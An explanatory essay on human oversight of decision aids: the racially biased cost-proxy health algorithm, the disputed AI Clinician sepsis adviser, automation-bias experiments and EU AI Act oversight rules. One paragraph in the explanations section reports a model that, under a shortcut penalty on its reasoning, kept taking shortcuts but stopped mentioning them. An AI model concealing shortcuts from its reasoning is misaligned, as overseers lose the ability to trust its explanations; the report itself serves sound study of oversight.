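Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used commercial algorithm of this type. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people in the US each year. The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, along with the algorithm's inputs, scores and objective.

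The algorithm scored patients by the predicted cost of their care in the coming year. The hospital wanted to know who would be ill, and cost was a convenient proxy because sicker patients usually cost more and insurers already record the bills. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less, on average, than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The algorithm therefore gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the cost gap, including poverty, lower trust in the health system and discrimination by doctors.

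The hospital automatically selected patients in the top 3% of scores for the programme. At that threshold, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the share of Black patients in the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

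### Why the doctors did not correct it

Anyone who checked the scores against later costs would have been reassured, because the scores predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. The algorithm also did not use race as an input. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten leading algorithms, including this one, it too judged them by how well they predicted cost.

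The hospital did ask doctors for their judgement. If a patient's score was above the 55th percentile, the patient's doctor received information from the medical records and considered whether the programme would help. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the patients who actually enrolled with simulated ways of filling the same number of places:

| Way of filling the places | Share of Black patients |
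|---|---|
| Actual enrolment, after doctors' review | 19.2% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% |
| Worst predicted health among patients with similar scores | 26.9% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% |
| Worst predicted health overall | 29.2% |

The doctors' review raised the share of Black patients by at most 0.9 percentage points more than choosing patients at random would have, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This suggests that the doctors corrected little of the bias, if any. However, the comparison is not a pure test of their judgement, because enrolment also depended on eligibility rules and other factors that the simulations left out.

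The hospital's review process probably made the bias hard to see. A doctor considering one patient had no reason to think the score was wrong, because the pattern appeared only across thousands of patients. Patients below the 55th percentile did not reach this review. Reviewers can remove a bad recommendation from a list, but they cannot easily notice that someone is missing from it.

### What happened when the proxy changed

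Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new algorithms on the same kind of data, including one to predict total cost and one to predict the number of active chronic conditions. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% by predicted cost and 26.7% of the top 3% by predicted conditions. The two algorithms looked similar by ordinary measures of accuracy: the patients chosen for predicted cost accounted for 16.5% of all costs, and those chosen for predicted illness accounted for 12.1%. Two proxies can therefore be highly correlated and still select very different people.

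The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Replacing cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers and the manufacturer then began working together on a better measure for a future version.

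This is strong evidence for the first view, since changing the proxy did far more than the doctors' review. But people first had to find the fault, which they did by comparing the scores with a measure of health that did not depend on cost. Nystrom (2020), in *How Should Risks Posed by Decision Support Be Managed?*, advises hospitals to ask what purpose a tool was built for, such as saving money, and whether patients and staff share that purpose. Asking this about the cost score would have given a hospital a reason to check the score against how ill patients were.

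### An adviser for sepsis

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can make organs fail. Doctors treat it partly with fluids through a drip and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels, but they often disagree about doses. In 2018 Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues introduced the AI Clinician, which learned from the records of 17,083 intensive care admissions to recommend doses. It used 48 measurements to place a patient in one of 750 states, and every four hours it recommended one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. Its reward was 100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if the patient had died.

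The designers tested the system on records of 79,073 other admissions, using survival in hospital as the outcome. On a scale from −100 to 100, they estimated the value of its recommendations at 84.5 and the value of the doctors' actual treatment at 56.9. The system recommended less fluid than doctors gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, while doctors gave them 17% of the time. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give doses close to those the system recommended.

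Nobody had treated a patient on its advice, so the designers had to estimate what would have happened from treatments that doctors had chosen for their own reasons. They used weighted importance sampling, which gives each patient's outcome the weight

$$w = \prod_t \frac{\pi_1(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

where $\pi_0(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that doctors would choose treatment $a_t$ for a patient in state $s_t$, and $\pi_1(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the system would. For this test, the designers had the system choose its preferred treatment 99% of the time and divided the other 1% among the remaining 24. Suppose doctors choose the system's preferred treatment half the time and one particular alternative the other half. Each agreement multiplies the patient's weight by $0.99/0.5 = 1.98$, and each disagreement multiplies it by about 0.0008. A single disagreement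 therefore almost removes a patient from the estimate.

### The dispute over its doses

In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) found it suspicious that a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors in the original evaluation. They suspected that the system also benefited from the evaluation method, because if it disagreed with doctors about the hardest cases, those patients' deaths would hardly count against it.

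They built their own version using data from 5,366 patients who had received both fluids and vasopressors. One patient's blood pressure was below the recommended minimum for hours, and this version recommended no treatment during much of that time.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the critics had tested a different model on a small part of the data and shown a single "cherry-picked" patient. The objection is fair, because one chart from another system cannot show what the AI Clinician would have recommended. They explained that the no-drug policy scored well because the method evaluated it only on patients who had needed no drugs, who were the healthiest. They argued that their own system could hardly be benefiting from the same bias, because it recommended more vasopressors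 than doctors gave.

The reply explains the suspicious result but doesn't restore much confidence in the method. As with the refugee assignments that Bastani and colleagues examined, a high score is weak evidence that a policy is good when a worthless policy can also score highly. The AI Clinician may have been better than the doctors, but this test could not show that.

The designers had also limited the system to treatments that doctors gave fairly often, much as supporters of the third view would advise. Even so, in 237 of the 750 states, no more than 5% of patients had received the treatment it recommended. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) summarises the critics' explanation of why such systems may recommend dangerous treatments to the sickest patients. Many of these patients die whatever their doctors do, so the usual treatments have reliably low estimated values, while a rare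 treatment may have a high estimate based on little data. A system that uses these estimates to choose drug doses is subject to the optimiser's curse.

The two groups also disagreed about what to reward. Jeter and colleagues wanted to reward the system for keeping blood pressure at a healthy level, so that it would learn the drugs' short-term effects. Komorowski and colleagues answered that treatments which improve such measures sometimes worsen long-term survival, and that senior doctors warn juniors against "making the numbers look good". Survival is much closer than blood pressure to what patients want, but it is harder to learn from because each patient supplies one result after many decisions.

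### Safety tests and successors

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022), Festor, Jia and colleagues, including several of the AI Clinician's original designers, tested the system for four hazards. One was giving no vasopressors and little or no fluid to a patient with very low blood pressure. Across 984,269 decision points, doctors made 21,489 hazardous choices, and the AI Clinician would have made 20,079. Retraining it with a 30-point penalty for each hazardous choice reduced the number to 18,929.

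The penalty therefore removed only about 6% of the system's hazardous recommendations. A hard constraint would have removed them all, but it would also have ruled out some good treatment, because doctors deliberately keep blood pressure high after certain brain haemorrhages. Not all the doctors' hazardous choices were mistakes, either. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that the data probably included some dying patients whose low blood pressure doctors had chosen not to treat.

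Komorowski and colleagues described the system in 2019 as a proof of concept, far from ready for clinical use. IEEE Spectrum's *“AI Clinician” Makes Treatment Plans for Patients With Sepsis* described a plan for a first trial in which doctors would not see the system's recommendations. The researchers would then compare outcomes between patients whose doctors had happened to make the same decisions as the system and other patients. Hiding the recommendations would protect patients from bad advice, but doctors might agree with the system mainly on easier cases, which could again make it look better than it is.

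A later system, OVISS, addresses the narrower question of when to add vasopressin to norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor. According to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, OVISS recommended adding it at a median norepinephrine dose of about 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, while doctors had waited until 0.37. *ABC’S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, advises caution because the estimated reduction in deaths was larger than randomised trials suggest. In those trials, the risk of death with vasopressin-type drugs was 0.95 times the risk without them, with a margin of error that includes the possibility of no benefit.

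Doctors can test a recommendation this simple without using the system. The VASSPR trial, described in its *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan*, randomly assigns periods of treatment in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho to an early or a late threshold for starting vasopressin, and compares deaths within 28 days. A plan that can change in 25 ways every four hours is much harder to test this way, so hospitals depend more on the doctor at the bedside to notice when it is wrong.

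### How often people follow wrong advice

Automation bias is undue trust in automated advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, when people follow incorrect advice, from errors of omission, when they miss a problem that the system did not flag. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) explains that researchers can measure errors of commission by recording people's own answers before showing them the advice, then counting how often they switch from a correct answer to follow wrong advice.

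The effect can be very large. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists' accuracy depended heavily on the suggestion:

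| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even with these figures, advice can help on average. If the least experienced radiologists would be right 70% of the time without help, then by the figures in the table, advice would improve their average as long as it was wrong less than about one time in six. But a bad proxy tends to fail in the same kind of case every time, as the cost score did with Black patients, so advice that helps on average may still regularly harm one group of people.

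Other experiments also find that wrong advice harms people's decisions. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic task in which 223 health professionals were significantly less accurate with wrong advice than with no advice. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians using an advanced language model showed significant automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if correcting it took extra effort or if they had a favourable attitude to AI.

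People also reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public on a task where they identified something, saw advice and could then change their answer. Automation bias occurred less than 10% of the time in both groups, and both were significantly more likely to reject correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. A fair test has to count how many good recommendations people reject, because a reviewer who rejects everything would also catch every harmful one.

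Part of the variation between studies may come from who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did tasks from their own work, the bias was much weaker or absent. But expertise doesn't always protect people, as the mammogram experiment showed, and the doctors who saw the cost scores were also doing their own jobs.

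### When doctors improved on bad advice

The most encouraging evidence again concerns sepsis. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) first tested a newer treatment adviser on past records, where it appeared better than doctors overall. In some kinds of complex case, however, it did significantly worse than in other cases, and its estimated value fell slightly below the doctors'. They then gave 228 US critical care physicians four to six complex cases each, with 14 to 16 possible treatments per case. Five experts who had not seen the system's advice had already rated every treatment.

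Each physician saw one of three kinds of advice, and treated one case without any:

| Advice shown | Physicians chose a best-rated treatment | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | not applicable |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than the advice itself, and significantly better than physicians who saw options to avoid. They also did better than physicians who saw no advice, but that difference was not statistically significant. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the physicians could overcome bad advice, but only weak evidence that the advice helped them.

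They did this largely by adjusting the recommendation. The treatments formed a grid, arranged by amount of fluid and amount of vasopressors, and physicians often chose a treatment one step away from the recommended one. When the recommendation was poor, these treatments were much more likely to be best-rated than those further away. One physician reported spending more time on the patient because it felt as if "someone else was watching over me judging my decision".

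Physicians still sometimes trusted the system too much. They chose the exact treatment it recommended in 26.8% of cases, compared with 8.0% when they had not seen the recommendation, and this increase was not significantly smaller when the recommendation was poor. Physicians who were shown treatments to avoid sometimes gave up a good treatment because the system had advised against it.

The researchers had expected several options to leave physicians freer to think for themselves, but some physicians found it confusing when the options conflicted. Alternatives could also confuse people in other settings, including public planning, where Brill proposed offering them. However, a planning board can study alternatives for months, while these physicians took a median of 106 seconds per case. Wiener warned that the value of human review depends on how much time people have for it.

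The experiment tested cases on paper, and the experts' ratings are a proxy for survival. Advice may also have less effect in ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, looked for signs that physicians were copying a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could not reliably distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it does not show that the physicians would have caught a serious error.

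### Do explanations help?

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations of recommendations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce undue trust when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone, which may account for the mixed results. For example, anyone can check a route through a maze by tracing it with a finger. But if checking a diagnosis takes as much work as making one, a reviewer may notice only that the explanation sounds sensible.

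An accurate explanation of the cost score might have listed a patient's past bills, diagnoses and medicines, all of which would have looked relevant to a doctor. It would have been more useful to explain that the score predicted spending, not illness. This is a fact about the score's objective and is the same for every patient.

Reviewers also need the explanation to match what the system did. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Google (October 2026) described a training run where a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A company that trains a decision aid to keep objectionable content out of its explanations may likewise get cleaner explanations without better decisions.

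Asking people to decide before they see the advice appears more dependable. *Trusting the Tool* lists this as one way to reduce undue trust. Deciding first also gives the reviewer something to compare with the recommendation. This works for a diagnosis or a dose, but few people could draw up a year's supply plan for a hospital before seeing the computer's version.

### What European law requires

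The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in hiring, credit and access to public services. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

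These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in June 2026 the EU adopted an amendment delaying them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that the EU did this because key technical standards were not ready. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. According to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*, the date is 2 August 2028 for systems that serve as safety components in products already covered by EU safety law.

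A right to overrule the system achieves little if people are penalised for using it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that overseers need to know they may override a recommendation, and that their careers must not suffer if doing so slows down the work. It also recommends training them on cases where the system is known to be wrong. Nystrom similarly wants hospitals to test tools in simulations designed to reveal where the tools fail, because manufacturers tend to choose situations in which their tools work well. An organisation could use such cases to measure how many of the system's errors its reviewers catch.

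Even well-trained reviewers with full authority might have missed the bias in the cost score, because no single recommendation showed it. To find it, someone had to collect thousands of scores and compare them with patients' actual health. The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for possible biases. That helps only if they compare the data with what people need, since the cost data in the American case accurately recorded what insurers had paid.
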